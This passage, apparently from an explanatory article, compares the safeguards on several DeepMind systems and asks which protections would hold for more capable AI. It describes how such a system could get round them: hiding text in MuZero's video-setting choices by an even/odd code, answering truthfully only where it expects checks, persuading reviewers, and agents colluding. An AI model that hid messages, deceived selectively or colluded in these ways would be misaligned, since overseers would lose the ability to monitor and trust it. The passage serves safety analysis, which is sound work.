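| AlphaDev | Yes | Yes for correctness, less so for speed | Yes, only processor instructions | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, writing Borg's formula | Yes | Partly, in a simulator | Yes, only changes to marked code | No |
| MuZero on YouTube | No | No | Yes, 256 settings | Yes |
| Cooling system, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes, only cooling settings | Yes |
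| Cooling system, 2018 | No | No | Yes, only cooling settings | Yes |

None of these systems is known to have caused serious harm, but the table can't show which protection was responsible. All of them could take only a few kinds of action, and all except AlphaEvolve had narrow ability. Either limit might have been enough to prevent harm. AlphaEvolve uses language models with broad knowledge, but engineers tested its formula before adopting it, and a formula with four inputs leaves little room for hidden behaviour.

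The cooling systems come closest to a controlled comparison, because DeepMind removed the operators' approval and kept the task the same. But the 2018 version also had its own safeguards. The comparison suggests that a narrow system with firm limits doesn't need human approval for each action, but it can't show that human approval would be enough to make a broadly capable system safe.

Greater ability could weaken the other protections. Deciding whether to adopt a system's output protects people only if they can judge that output, and a capable system may produce plans they can't understand, or may predict which descriptions will persuade them.

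Limits on actions can weaken too. For a ten-minute video, MuZero makes 18,000 choices from 256 possible settings. A system that used even-numbered settings for 0 and odd-numbered settings for 1 could hide about a page of text in those choices with little effect on the picture. The settings are a safe set of actions for MuZero because it has no message to send and no knowledge of language, but they might not be safe for a system that could write.

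Verification is more reliable, at least in mathematics. The AI that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was far more capable than AlphaTensor, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities could still check the proof by computer. This requires an exact statement of what counts as correct and a checker without exploitable faults. When checking every answer would take too much work, Bostrom suggests verifying a random sample. But he warns that a deceptive system might answer truthfully only when it expects that people could check, so correct answers throughout the sample would not show whether it is truthful on questions that nobody can check.

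Developers give up the protection of narrow ability when they build a general system. Withholding information from the system may not replace that protection. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI given only chemistry data could still infer a great deal about the people who collected the data. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 proposal that narrow agents might operate safely if their abilities are limited enough, but they warn that several such agents could collude.

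To learn which protections are enough for a more capable system, researchers would have to remove them one at a time from a system with broad abilities. They could begin with models too weak to do serious damage, but a protection that works on those models might fail on a stronger one.
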